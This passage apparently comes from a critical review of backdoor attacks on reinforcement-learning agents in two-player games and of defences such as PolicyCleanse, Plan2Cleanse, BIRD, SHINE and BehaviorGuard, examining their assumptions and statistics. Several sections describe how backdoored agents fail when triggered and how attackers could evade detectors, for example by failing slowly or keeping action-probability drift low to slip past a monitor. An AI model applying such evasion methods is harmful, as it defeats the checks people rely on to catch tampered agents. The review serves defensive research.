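Chen and colleagues measured an average delay of 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer for the phone network, where a correction takes only 50 simulated steps. That is fast enough for the controller. They give no times for the robots, but at the same speed per step, a 2,000-step correction would take about a second. Correcting a hosted agent would be much slower, because every simulated step also requires a query to the developer's server. At 20 milliseconds per query, a 2,000-step correction would take 40 seconds, unless the developer let the defender run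 hundreds of copies at once.

PolicyCleanse's search is much easier to run on a hosted agent because it only needs to start new matches. Each attempt against a humanoid lasts 60 steps, so 1,000 attempts would take about 20 minutes at the same query speed. The defender would learn whether the agent has a trigger that this search can find, but would have no protection during a match.

Replanning also has a weakness that more computing power would not fix, because it changes the agent's moves but not what the agent has seen. A BackdooRL agent stores the trigger in its memory, so the trigger will still be there when the opponent returns to normal play and the defender hands back control. A humanoid that gets through the critical moment without falling may recover as its memory fades. An ant keeps playing to lose for more than 200 steps, so a few early corrections would help it less. This may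 be one reason for the weaker result with ants, although Chen and colleagues attribute it to failures that are subtler and more spread out.

### Does a triggered agent lose reward quickly?

Both defences assume that an agent performs noticeably worse soon after it sees the trigger. This is reasonable for BackdooRL, because the agent has to fail before its memory of the trigger fades.

However, an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to make the agent fail more gradually. Guo and colleagues tested this adaptive attack, and PolicyCleanse failed to detect the backdoored agent in any of the four games.

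Adapting the attack reduced its effect by more than 19.6% compared with ordinary BackdooRL, and the agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail. In every game except Run to Goal with humanoids, the triggered agent did little worse than one that had seen no trigger. Guo and colleagues argue that an attack this weak no longer serves its purpose, and that a slower failure gives people more time to notice and take control of the agent. But they list sensitivity to adaptive attacks as a limitation of their method, and accept that someone may find a better way to evade it.

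The reply is fairly convincing for BackdooRL. A defence that forces the attacker to give up much of the damage is useful even if it fails to detect what is left. But Guo and colleagues tested only one agent per game and one way of adapting, so a more skilful attacker might give up less damage than they measured. Part of the loss also comes from the LSTM's limited memory. A developer who hosts the agent as a program can store a permanent record that the trigger has appeared, and would therefore lose less damage by making the agent fail more slowly.

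Whether people would notice a slow failure depends on what the agent does. If a robot gets steadily worse in front of an audience, someone has time to stop it. A trading agent that loses a little every day may look unlucky, but people would quickly notice if it lost everything in a minute.

Chen and colleagues also tested the premise by making the rewards less informative. Plan2Cleanse's detection rate hardly changed when they added random noise to every reward, or when they removed all rewards except +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the match. The second result is surprising for humanoids, because the search looks only ten moves ahead and matches rarely end that soon. Perhaps the simulations ran to the end of the match in this test, or the search for falls accounted for most of the detections. The agents were still BackdooRL agents that failed fast, so the test shows that the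 search can work with poor reward signals, but not that it can find a slow failure.

Yu and colleagues object to the premise more broadly. They argue that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, and reward-based detectors will then miss it. As evidence, they tested two defences that retrain the agent, BIRD and SHINE, against an attack that keeps its altered rewards within limits. On a scale where 1 means full recovery to clean performance, BIRD's score fell from 0.883 to 0.641 and SHINE's from 1.074 to 0.722.

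This evidence has little bearing on PolicyCleanse or Plan2Cleanse, which Yu and colleagues did not include in that test. The attack limits the rewards that the attacker writes into the training data, but PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse use the rewards the agent earns in test matches, which can still fall sharply when the trigger appears.

SCAB is a better example of what Yu and colleagues mean. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained return to normal play after a few planted moves, so a single trigger may not hurt their results. PolicyCleanse uses the 50 steps after the probing opponent stops to determine whether it has found a trigger. If the planted response lasts four steps, the agent plays normally for at least 46 of those 50.

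With the four-step idle trigger used in most of the Atari experiments, the waiting period would itself set off the backdoor repeatedly. The reference runs would also set it off, so the agent's poor results would again look normal.

The threshold also works poorly for Atari scores. Over 50 steps of Pong, most reference runs could easily end with the same score. The median absolute deviation would then be zero and the threshold would equal the median, so the defender would flag a typical run. Plan2Cleanse should be easier to adapt because it scores the agent at every step, including during the trigger, and lets the defender choose what counts as failure. Neither team tested its method on SCAB. To find this kind of backdoor, a defender would probably have to repeat each candidate sequence many times in one match and compare the total with matches in which the opponent made other moves equally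 often.

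## A defender who can inspect, retrain or monitor the agent

A user who holds the agent's weights can try to train a backdoor away without finding its trigger. Wang and colleagues tested this on their BackdooRL agents. They recorded 1,000 normal matches, trained each agent on them for 200 passes and then showed it the trigger again in 1,000 games. The trigger had lowered each agent's win rate, and the last column gives the share of that drop that the extra training reversed.

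| Game | Win rate, no trigger | After trigger | After trigger, fine-tuned | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | −13% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

The fall in win rate from 9.9% to 5.0% is about four times what chance typically produces, and Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Most triggered matches in that game ended in ties before fine-tuning, and the researchers report only win rates for the fine-tuned agent, so it is unclear whether it lost more often or tied more often. Another 500 passes changed the win rates by at most about one percentage point.

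### Why normal play teaches so little

A BackdooRL agent chooses its move from its observation $s$ and its memory $m$. After the trigger, $m$ takes values that are rare in normal matches, and the failing moves depend on those values. Recordings of normal matches contain almost no examples of these values, so training on the recordings changes the failing moves only if it happens to alter weights that they share with normal play. The agent also already plays normal matches well, so training has few errors to correct, which would explain why 500 more passes made no difference.

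Disturbance of this kind could account for the partial recovery in Sumo and with the ants, but it is unreliable. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, fine-tuned BackdooRL agents in normal play too, and the triggered win rate of their ants went from 22.5% to 21.5%. (This is a different Chen from the one behind Plan2Cleanse.)

SCAB agents learn from rewards, and normal play does not reward them for idling after a trigger. The only pressure to stop comes from what they lose by idling, $C(s)$, which is close to zero in many positions. Fine-tuning should therefore remove the response first in positions where idling hurts the agent most, and leave it in place where idling is harmless.

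Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Surround agent against normal players for 128,000 extra steps, and the trigger success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%. They measured that rate with triggers at random moments, but measured returns against opponents who chose when to use the trigger. When triggers filled 5% of play, the agent lost 2.0 points per match to them before fine-tuning and 0.7 afterwards. At 30% of play, the loss fell from 8.3 points to 6.3. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the losses proportionally more than it reduced the trigger success rate, mainly against an opponent who used the trigger sparingly.

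The test was also short. A Surround match lasts well over 1,000 steps, so the test's 128,000 steps cover about 100 matches, while Atari agents often train for tens of millions of steps. The success rate barely moved over the last 25,600 steps, but that is only about 20 matches. Liu and colleagues compare fine-tuning to lowering the rate at which the training opponent shows the trigger, and point out that SCAB still works at low rates. The comparison is weak because even at a low rate the opponent still rewards the agent for obeying the trigger, which no one does during fine-tuning.

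Fine-tuning a SCAB agent requires normal opponents of reasonable strength, and a user who has them could have trained the agent without the downloaded opponent.

### Using the agent's own value estimates

A defender who knew the trigger could put it into the training matches. BIRD tries to recover the trigger from the trained agent. It requires the policy, a clean environment and the agent's value network, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation. Reinforcement learning often trains such a network alongside the policy.

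The method relies on how most backdoor attacks work. If the attacker paid the agent heavily for taking bad actions after the trigger, the value network will have learned to expect high rewards when the trigger appears. BIRD therefore looks for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that makes the agent most optimistic:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q(s+\Delta, a)\right]$$

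$Q(s,a)$ is the value network's estimate for action $a$ in state $s$. Extra terms favour a $\Delta$ that is small and compact, like a patch on a screen. The defender then adds $\Delta$ to the observations in real play and measures the actual reward. A clean agent should do about as well as before or better, while a backdoored one should do much worse even though its value estimates are high.

To remove the backdoor, the defender finds the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to $\Delta$, resets them to zero and retrains the agent with $\Delta$ present. A penalty keeps the agent's behaviour in clean states close to the original. The defender resets the neurons because the recovered trigger rarely matches the real one exactly, but both tend to activate many of the same neurons. In You Shall Not Pass, the repaired agents won 46.7% of triggered matches with the reset and 29.5% without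 it.

It is surprising that this works on BackdooRL agents. Their final network learns by copying recorded moves, so it is never rewarded for failing, and nothing would teach a value network to overrate the trigger. *BIRD* maintains that the method carries over directly. One possible explanation is that the search finds some unusual input that disrupts the agent's play, and that retraining on it makes the agent more robust in general.

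BIRD's detection results give some reason for doubt. The researchers tested it on five backdoored and five clean agents per game and reported an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed backdoors and false alarms. In You Shall Not Pass, BIRD scored 0.667, the same score a detector would get by calling all ten agents backdoored.

BIRD's threshold is also poorly suited to competitive games. The defender flags an agent if $\Delta$ lowers its reward by at least 90% of the largest difference possible in the environment. If that difference is the gap between losing every match and winning every match, an agent that wins about half its matches can lose only about half of it, which is too little to be flagged. The researchers say that the threshold should change for agents whose play is not close to optimal, which by this measure includes any agent facing an equally skilled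 opponent.

A developer can also defeat the search by withholding the value network, which the agent does not need to play, or by attaching a clean one. *BIRD* discusses both cases as harder versions of the problem.

### Working backwards from lost matches

In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) use neither the value network nor the clean environment. They argue that a clean environment may be too expensive for an ordinary user to build, for example when the agent drives a car. Their defender instead records the agent where it normally operates, including times when the attacker shows the trigger and the agent fails.

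SHINE first fits a statistical model that predicts each match's result from its sequence of states and actions. The model gives every step a weight, and the steps with the largest weights in lost matches are the most likely to contain the trigger. The defender then looks for the few observation features that are enough to make the agent choose the same action at those steps. The search uses a mask $m$ (unrelated to the agent's memory), where $m_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is kept and 0 if it is hidden. The defender hides as many features as possible while keeping $\pi(s \odot m)$ close to $\pi(s)$, where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Against BackdooRL, the remaining features should describe the opponent's body, and their average over the suspicious steps gives the trigger sequence.

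Finally, the defender retrains the agent with PPO in an environment where the trigger still appears, while limiting how much the agent's behaviour can change in states that look clean. Yuan and colleagues prove bounds on the result, but their proof that the agent keeps its performance in clean play depends on separating clean states from triggered ones, which the defender has to do using the recovered trigger.

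The next table gives the triggered win rates that the BIRD and SHINE teams reported for their own defences. Both teams also tried simple retraining, BIRD's in normal play and SHINE's with the trigger present.

| Game | BIRD, before and after | Simple retraining, no trigger | SHINE, before and after | Simple retraining, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5% → 46.7% | 18.4% | 17.9% → 48.2% | 27.8% |
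| Sumo (humanoids) | 11.2% → 25.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% → 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 22.5% → 43.1% | 21.5% | 16.2% → 52.4% | 37.6% |

The two columns on simple retraining support the explanation given above. Retraining without the trigger changed the win rates by less than two points. Retraining with the trigger present raised them by 10 to 21 points, even though the agent was not told what the trigger was. However, it also lowered the agent's win rate without the trigger from 49.8% to 38.4% in You Shall Not Pass. SHINE left that figure at 49.5%, and BIRD lowered its own agents' from 52.8% to 48.2%.

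Wenbo Guo and Dawn Song helped create BackdooRL and also worked on both defences, so the defence teams were well placed to reproduce the attack accurately.

SHINE's data requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. In Pong, Yuan and colleagues needed as few as 20 failed runs alongside 180 successful ones. They describe a trigger that appears 10% of the time at every step as very infrequent, but in a robot match of 60 steps, the opponent would start at least one trigger 99.8% of the time. If an attacker instead used the trigger in one match out of 100, only one or two of every 100 lost matches would contain it, because a clean agent in these games loses about half its matches anyway. Most of the model's explanations would then be of ordinary defeats.

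Retraining is similarly difficult because, in the robot games, the agent's environment includes the attacker's player. Yuan and colleagues had built that player, so they could run it for as long as they liked. A user who had lost a few matches to a stranger would have to build an opponent that copied the recovered trigger moves, and any errors in those moves would carry over into the retraining.

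SHINE also defends an agent only after it has been attacked, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker wins some games before the defender has anything to analyse.

### Filtering what the agent sees

Another defence, proposed by Bharti, Zhang, Singla and Zhu in 2022, cleans the agent's observations without changing its weights. The defender collects observations from play known to be free of triggers and uses a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary. The agent then receives $UU^{\top}s$ in place of each observation $s$, where the columns of $U$ are those directions. This projection onto the "safe subspace" removes most of a grey trigger square in the corner of a screen, because that corner hardly changes in ordinary play.

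The observations have to be clean because the method treats whatever varies in them as safe. If the trigger appeared often in the sample, the defender would keep its direction too.

Filtering observations to a safe subspace does not remove a trigger made of the opponent's moves. When a humanoid stands still, its joint angles and velocities also occur in normal play, such as at the start of a match. Each observation therefore already lies in the safe subspace, and only the duration of the behaviour makes it a trigger. A stricter filter could hide the opponent's posture, but the agent needs that information to play. *BIRD* and *SHINE* both restrict this defence to triggers that alter the observation, and Yuan and colleagues add that it requires discrete actions.

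Triggers that resemble ordinary observations are hard to defend against even with a single agent. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) found that filtering was inadequate against them in Breakout and proposed monitoring the agent's neural activations instead. The defender needs access to the network during play to do this. According to Yu and colleagues, this method can detect a backdoor but does not stop the agent from acting on it.

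### Watching the agent's action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, the defence by Yu and colleagues, monitors the agent's outputs and replaces some of its moves when they look wrong. It does not need the trigger, the rewards or any retraining. At each step $t$, it compares the probability $p_{t,k}$ that the agent gives to action $k$ with the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that probability in clean runs:

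$$z_{t,k} = \frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}, \qquad \text{BDS}_t = \frac{z_{t,1}^2 + z_{t,2}^2 + \dots + z_{t,K}^2}{2}$$

BDS stands for behavioural drift score, $K$ is the number of actions, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent has three actions with average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities on one step are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is about 12. If every probability is within one standard deviation of its average, the score is at most 1.5.

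The detector judges a whole run by combining the average score with the share of steps whose scores are rare. It raises an alarm if the total exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

In single-agent games, backdoored agents' drift scores are more spread out than clean agents' scores. Yu and colleagues found the reverse in Sumo, where a clean agent's scores vary widely because it has to react to an opponent, while the BackdooRL agent's scores are unusually concentrated. They attribute this concentration to the attack imposing a fixed strategy. The training method is another possible cause, since BackdooRL agents learn by imitation and clean agents usually learn by reinforcement learning. If Yu and colleagues' clean agents also learned by reinforcement learning, the detector could be picking out agents trained by imitation, whether or not they have a backdoor. Testing it on an agent trained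 to imitate a clean agent would settle the question.

The reversed pattern is a problem for a detector that flags high or rare scores, because concentrated scores should include fewer rare ones. For competitive games, Yu and colleagues add a third measure, how sharply the density of the scores changes from one step to the next. In You Shall Not Pass, the full detector caught 92% of triggered matches with a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 52% without the third measure. These figures compare matches with and without the trigger, so they show that the detector can identify a backdoor in use, but not that it can find a dormant one before the user deploys the agent.

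### Replacing suspicious moves

BehaviorGuard intervenes when the drift score has been above its 95th percentile for five steps in a row. BehaviorGuard then replaces each move with probability 0.5 for as long as the score stays high. The replacement is the most common action at that step number in clean runs, regardless of the current position.

This could work in an Atari game where matches unfold in much the same way. In Breakout, agents with BehaviorGuard scored 517.8 after the trigger, compared with 445.3 for agents with neither BehaviorGuard nor the trigger, so the stored moves may simply be good ones. It is harder to see why it would work for a humanoid in a fight, where the right force on a knee depends on how the body is leaning. A force that suited step 40 of another match could easily knock the robot over. Yet the reported recovery is almost complete. The figures are win rates after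 the trigger, except in the last row.

| Defence | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo (humanoids) | Run to Goal (ants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| Simple retraining | 27.7% | 27.8% | 37.4% |
| BIRD | 43.6% | 29.3% | 42.4% |
| SHINE | 47.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| BehaviorGuard | 47.8% | 36.6% | 49.7% |
| None, and no trigger | 48.7% | 33.0% | 49.9% |

In You Shall Not Pass, BehaviorGuard leads SHINE by 0.6 points, a gap that chance could easily produce over 1,000 matches. The supplement reports 50.2% for what appears to be the same test of BehaviorGuard, which differs from the main paper's figure by more than 0.6 points. BehaviorGuard's 4.5-point lead with the ants is more substantial. Simple retraining recovered more than half of the lost win rate in two of the three games, although Yu and colleagues say it fails in all three.

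As described earlier, Yu and colleagues' attack based on adversarial inception, which limits its altered rewards, lowered the recovery scores of BIRD and SHINE. BehaviorGuard scored 1.090 against this attack and 1.054 against the ordinary attacks, where 1 means full recovery. The result is plausible because BehaviorGuard never uses rewards, so limits on them should not affect it. But Yu and colleagues do not name the environments included in the average, and adversarial inception was originally tested only in single-agent environments, so the 1.090 can't be taken as a result about two-player games.

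### A score for discrete actions in games without them

The drift score needs a list of $K$ actions with a probability for each, which Pong has. A humanoid in Sumo can set each of its 17 joints to any value within a range. Its policy usually outputs a Gaussian distribution for each joint, so the probability of any exact action is zero. The supplement's version for several agents still needs a probability for each numbered action, and its correction step picks the action with the highest probability.

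Yu and colleagues describe the robot games as a test with continuous actions, but their conclusion lists continuous-action policies as future work for the correction method. They must have adapted the score. They could have divided each joint's range into, say, ten intervals, giving 170 probabilities for a humanoid, or used the centre of each bell curve in place of a probability. These choices would produce different scores and false alarm rates. The formulas do not show which method they used, so anyone repeating the robot experiments will have to check the team's code.

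### Where the clean runs come from

In Yu and colleagues' threat model, the defender has only the final policy. The means, standard deviations, thresholds and replacement moves come from clean runs, and the paper does not specify whose runs they are.

The monitor's calibration data could come from a clean agent of the same kind, but a user who had one could deploy it instead of the suspect agent. The data could also come from the suspect agent playing against opponents the user trusts. This is realistic for a user with a simulator, and calibration took only about 19 minutes in the Atari games. However, any drift that the dormant backdoor causes would then be part of the baseline, so the monitor could detect the trigger when it takes effect but could not reveal the backdoor beforehand. Yu and colleagues also mention logs of past play, which are safe only if no attacker appears in them.

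Whichever source the user chooses, the runs must resemble future matches. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that new opponents may require recalibration. Agents in competitive games normally face new opponents, and the attacker is likely to be one of them.

The other defences also rely on more than their threat models suggest.

| Defence | Access the threat model grants | What the defender also needs |
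|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Policy, value network, clean environment | A value network that reflects the backdoor |
| SHINE | Policy and the environment where it operates | Lost matches with the trigger in them, and an opponent who keeps showing it during retraining |
| BehaviorGuard | Final policy | Action probabilities, clean runs and opponents like the future ones |

### Attackers who know about the monitor

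Yu and colleagues have not tested an attacker who tries to keep drift low, and they leave this to future work. Such an attacker might exploit the drift formula, which compares each probability with a single average for all positions and so does not measure whether an action suits the current position. Suppose a Pong agent normally moves up 40% of the time and down 40% of the time, and is nearly certain of its choice at each step. Moving up gets the same score whether the ball is above or below the paddle, so a triggered agent could miss every ball by moving away from it while its drift scores stayed ordinary. The attacker would also have to keep the step-to-step changes looking normal, which seems possible for someone who controls all of the training.

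SCAB may get past BehaviorGuard's correction step without being designed to. Its planted response in Pong lasts four steps, and BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five suspicious steps in a row. Unless a neighbouring step also looked suspicious, the agent would be playing normally again before the monitor intervened. Yu and colleagues did not test BehaviorGuard against SCAB. The adaptive attacks in *BIRD* and *SHINE* do not settle the question either, since both teams ran them in single-agent Atari games with patches on the screen.

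The trading firm from the first section has the downloaded agent's weights and a market simulator, but no clean version of the agent and no budget for retraining, so it can't use fine-tuning or the repair stages of BIRD and SHINE. BehaviorGuard looks like the best fit, because the firm could calibrate it on the agent's own simulated trades. But the planted behaviour is to overpay for a share, which may take a single order, so the firm would have to react to one suspicious step instead of five. The threshold is set so that about 5% of normal steps exceed it. An agent making 10,000 decisions a day would therefore cause about 500 false alarms, and the monitor would replace about 250 sound decisions with whatever the agent usually does at that time of day.

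## How the assumptions shape the measured results

Win rates and detection rates in these papers usually depend on both the backdoor's effect and the researchers' choices about what to count and what to compare it with. Some of those choices change the results more than switching methods does.

### What a tie is worth

Wang and colleagues measure BackdooRL mainly by how much the trigger lowers the agent's win rate. This measure suits an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from winning. An attacker who wants to win the match needs the agent to lose, and in Run to Goal with humanoids the trigger made the agent less likely to lose. The next table gives each result without and then with the trigger, and its third column counts a tie as half a win.

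| Game | Agent's win rate | Agent's score, ties as half a win | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 52.5% → 25.0% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 47.5% → 44.6% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.9% → 17.0% | 49.9% → 17.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% → 10.9% | 49.2% → 38.3% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

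Run to Goal with humanoids is BackdooRL's best result by win rate and its worst by the tie-adjusted score. Ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%, so the attack kept the agent from winning without making the opponent win. BackdooRL reports that the agent's rate of losing rose by between 4% and 33%. That is true of the other three games, but in this one the rate fell by 31.4 points.

Suppose a tie is worth a fraction $v$ of a win to the opponent. The trigger then changes the opponent's average result in this game by

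$$-31.4 + 68.6\,v$$

percentage points, which is positive only if $v$ is above about 0.46. In a league that gives three points for a win and one for a draw, $v$ is one third, and using the trigger would cost the opponent 8.5 points. In a title match where a draw lets the champion keep the title, $v$ is 1 for the champion, who would gain 37.2 points. Under the game's own rewards, a tie costs both players 1000. The trigger would then lower the agent's average final reward from −58 to −802 and the opponent's from +44 to −584, so the attacker would suffer nearly as much as the victim.

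Ties also change which triggers look best. With a ten-step trigger in the same game, the agent won 14.9% of matches and tied 84.6%, so the opponent won only about 0.5%. The agent's tie-adjusted score was 57.2%, better than without a trigger. In Sumo, the trigger of bending the left arm lowered the agent's win rate more than the trigger of standing still. But with the bent-arm trigger, 89.0% of matches were ties and the opponent won only 7.3%, compared with 34.4% with the standing-still trigger.

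The same ambiguity affects defences. Yu and colleagues report that BehaviorGuard raised the triggered agent's win rate in Sumo from 15.9% to 36.6%, but they give no tie rates. The tie-adjusted score rose by 20.7 points if all the extra wins replaced losses, but by half that if they all replaced ties.

### A clean agent facing the same trigger

An agent can do worse after a trigger because of its backdoor, or because the opponent's odd moves would make the match harder for any agent. The odd moves can also make the match easier, for example when the opponent stands still in a race. Separating these effects takes four measurements. Let $B_0$ and $B_1$ be the backdoored agent's average result without and with the trigger, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ the same for a clean agent. The difference-in-differences measure, a standard tool in economics, is

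$$E = (B_0 - B_1) - (C_0 - C_1)$$

It takes the backdoored agent's drop and subtracts whatever drop the same trigger causes in a clean agent.

Liu and colleagues report all four numbers for SCAB in Pong, for agents trained with PPO and a CNN. When trigger moves filled 30% of play, the clean agent's return rose from 18.9 to 19.4, presumably because an opponent that keeps pausing plays slightly worse. The return of the attacked agent, which was trained with a 3% chance of a trigger starting at each step, fell from 15.3 to 9.4. Relative to the clean agent, the attacked agent therefore lost $5.9 + 0.5 = 6.4$ points.

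| Chance of starting a trigger in training | Trigger success rate | Return, no triggers → 30% triggers | Effect $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.4% | 18.8 → 11.9 | 7.4 |
| 2% | 34.7% | 18.8 → 12.7 | 6.6 |
| 3% | 34.4% | 15.3 → 9.4 | 6.4 |
| 4% | 51.3% | 14.8 → 11.5 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 55.4% | 12.2 → 10.5 | 2.2 |

Further down the table, the trigger success rate rises while the damage from the trigger falls. At 5%, the trigger works more than half the time, but the agent already plays so poorly that triggering it does little further harm. It scores 8.9 points less than a clean agent when both face the same triggers, and 6.7 of those points are lost even without triggers. An attacker who just wants a bad agent could count all 8.9 points as success, but one who needs the agent to pass the user's tests first can count only the 2.2 points caused by the trigger.

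The measure assumes that without its backdoor, the attacked agent would have reacted to the trigger as the clean one did. That is reasonable at 1%, where the two play about equally well. At 5%, the attacked agent is weaker and could benefit more from an idle opponent, so 2.2 may be too low.

Correcting for the clean agent's result changes the estimate by only half a point in Pong, but the correction can be larger in other games. Liu and colleagues also tested a four-player volleyball version of Pong in which the attacker is the victim's teammate. The triggers lowered a clean agent's return from 12.1 to 10.4 in that game, and the attacked agent's from 10.0 to 3.3. About a quarter of the attacked agent's drop is what any player would lose with a teammate who keeps stopping.

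Liu and colleagues give no such comparison for Boxing, where they report their largest drop. Their Surround test against a normal opponent can't substitute for one, because that opponent was already losing by 9.63 out of a possible 10 points, so its score could hardly have fallen further.

BackdooRL does not measure $C_1$, because Wang and colleagues' baseline is two normal agents playing without the trigger. In Run to Goal with ants, the other three numbers give a backdoor effect of $E = C_1 - 24.9$. If a clean ant won 60% of races against an opponent that paused at the start, the effect would be about 35 points, more than the 26-point drop in the agent's win rate. If the pause confused the clean ant and it won only 40%, the effect would be about 15 points. The first case seems more likely in a race, but Gleave and colleagues showed that odd behaviour can beat agents nobody tampered with.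 Measuring $C_1$ would have taken another 1,000 matches per game with agents the researchers already had.

Chen and colleagues showed the triggers to a clean humanoid, which gives $C_1$ and $B_1$ but not the untriggered results. Some of the 12.3-point gap between the clean and backdoored humanoids could therefore come from the backdoored humanoid playing worse even without the triggers, as it does for SCAB at the higher rates.

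### Clean agents with a different kind of network

Guo and colleagues report that PolicyCleanse classified all 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents correctly in each of four settings. But in every setting except Sumo, only the backdoored agents are LSTMs. Calling every LSTM backdoored, without looking for triggers, would also classify all 300 agents in those three settings correctly. The same rule would be right for half the Sumo agents, giving an accuracy of 87.5% across all four settings.

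PolicyCleanse does not account for the type of network, which could affect its measurements. It evaluates an agent largely by the 50 steps after the strange moves stop. A network without memory can play normally again as soon as it has recovered its balance, but an LSTM's memory can prolong the disturbance even without a backdoor. The comparison therefore confounds the effects of a backdoor with those of memory.

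Sumo avoids this problem, but the backdoored Sumo agents tend to fall at almost any unfamiliar move. PolicyCleanse did not have to distinguish a clean LSTM from one that responds only to a narrow trigger in any of the four settings. Its perfect score is still good evidence that it can find triggers in BackdooRL agents, but weaker evidence that it would not flag a clean LSTM.

### One success among many searches

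PolicyCleanse flags an agent if any of its searches finds a trigger. If each search succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $K$ searches flag the agent with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

$p$ is the chance that a single search detects the trigger in a backdoored agent or raises a false alarm on a clean one. Extra searches increase the overall chance of both. The table uses the lowest detection success rates that Guo and colleagues report, 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, and a hypothetical false alarm rate of 0.1% per search.

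| Searches per agent | Backdoored ants flagged | Backdoored humanoids flagged | Clean agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 36.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 74.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5.8% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 39.4% |

Guo and colleagues also say that three random seeds are enough to detect every backdoor. At the rates in the table, however, a 99% chance of detection would take 38 searches for ants and 11 for humanoids. Their claim is more consistent with another of their results, an accuracy of about 80% with one seed in three of the games, which would rise to 99.2% with three seeds. The lower rates in the table may come from agents whose backdoors are harder to detect, such as those that stand still or move at random once triggered. A user who doesn't know which kind they have should plan for the lower rates.

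The formula also assumes that a search is equally likely to succeed on every backdoored agent. If 23.2% of searches succeeded on half the backdoored ants and none succeeded on the other half, the average would still be 11.6%, but no number of searches would catch more than half of them. Guo and colleagues caught all of their backdoored ants, so this extreme case doesn't describe their agents, but it could describe agents with narrower triggers.

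Their false alarm rate is uncertain despite the perfect score. Finding no triggers in 50 clean agents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false alarm rate of up to 5.8% per agent. In a repository of 1,000 agents, ten of them backdoored, a detector that caught all ten and falsely flagged 5.8% of the rest would produce about 67 alarms, 57 of them for clean agents. The same detector would score very well in a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored agents.

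The "normal agent" in Chen and colleagues' results table is a backdoored agent that nobody triggers, so its row of zeros shows only that ordinary play does not count as a trigger. They checked clean agents separately and found no triggers. In another test, with noisy rewards, they report no false positives in 100,000 episodes. At their limit of 1,000 episodes per search, that is 100 full searches, so the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% per search. At that rate, searching each agent ten times would flag about a quarter of clean agents.

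A tester could reduce false alarms by flagging an agent only after three successful searches. With 500 searches and a false alarm rate of 0.1% per search, this rule would flag about 1.4% of clean agents, compared with 39.4% if one success were enough. A backdoored ant would still almost certainly be flagged, since about 58 of the 500 searches would succeed on average. A single success would still be worth investigating because it may reveal a natural weakness.

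### How much searching is a fair amount

Chen and colleagues' limit of 1,000 episodes favours Plan2Cleanse, which does not have to train a neural network first. This advantage is fair if the user pays for every episode.

Dividing the same episode budget into several searches can also raise the success rate. With humanoids, PolicyCleanse succeeded in 60.9% of searches of 1,000 episodes, so three independent searches would find a trigger about 94% of the time, compared with about 80% for one search of 3,000. For ants, three short searches using random moves would succeed about 93% of the time, close to the 94.6% that Plan2Cleanse achieved with a third of the episodes. For humanoids, three such random searches would succeed only about 9% of the time, so guided search has a much clearer advantage there.

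Episodes also vary in length. A PolicyCleanse attempt takes 60 simulated steps against a humanoid and 90 against an ant. PolicyCleanse reports its training in iterations, and 2,500 iterations took about six hours for ants, or nearly nine seconds each. That is a long time for 90 simulated steps, so an iteration may contain many attempts, or the timing may cover several searches at once. Reporting the total number of simulated steps would avoid this uncertainty.

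The amounts of data used for repair differ much more. Chen and colleagues retrained their backdoored robots with PolicyCleanse on 50,000 state-action pairs, to keep the resources it needed close to those of their own method. Guo and colleagues had used 100,000 normal matches for each humanoid game. At 60 steps per match, that is six million pairs, so the retrained humanoid that won 39.7% of matches had learned from less than 1% as much data as Guo and colleagues used.

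Equal budgets are also hard to define when one defence, retraining, is done once and the other, replanning, is repeated in every match. Plan2Cleanse simulates about 2,000 steps to correct one move by a robot, so after 25 corrected moves it has simulated as many steps as there were pairs in the retraining data. Retraining would take less computation than replanning for a user who meets the trigger often, but more for one who meets it rarely.

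### Repairs that beat the clean agent

Plan2Cleanse raised the humanoids' win rate against triggers from 34.7% to 53.3%, which is 6.3 points above the clean agent's and amounts to recovering 151% of the gap between the backdoored and clean agents. Removing a backdoor should bring an agent back to about the clean agent's level, so the excess probably comes from something else, most likely the planning itself. The defended agent runs hundreds of short simulations before each corrected move, which the clean agent doesn't do. Chen and colleagues also credit replanning with making the robot more stable in general.

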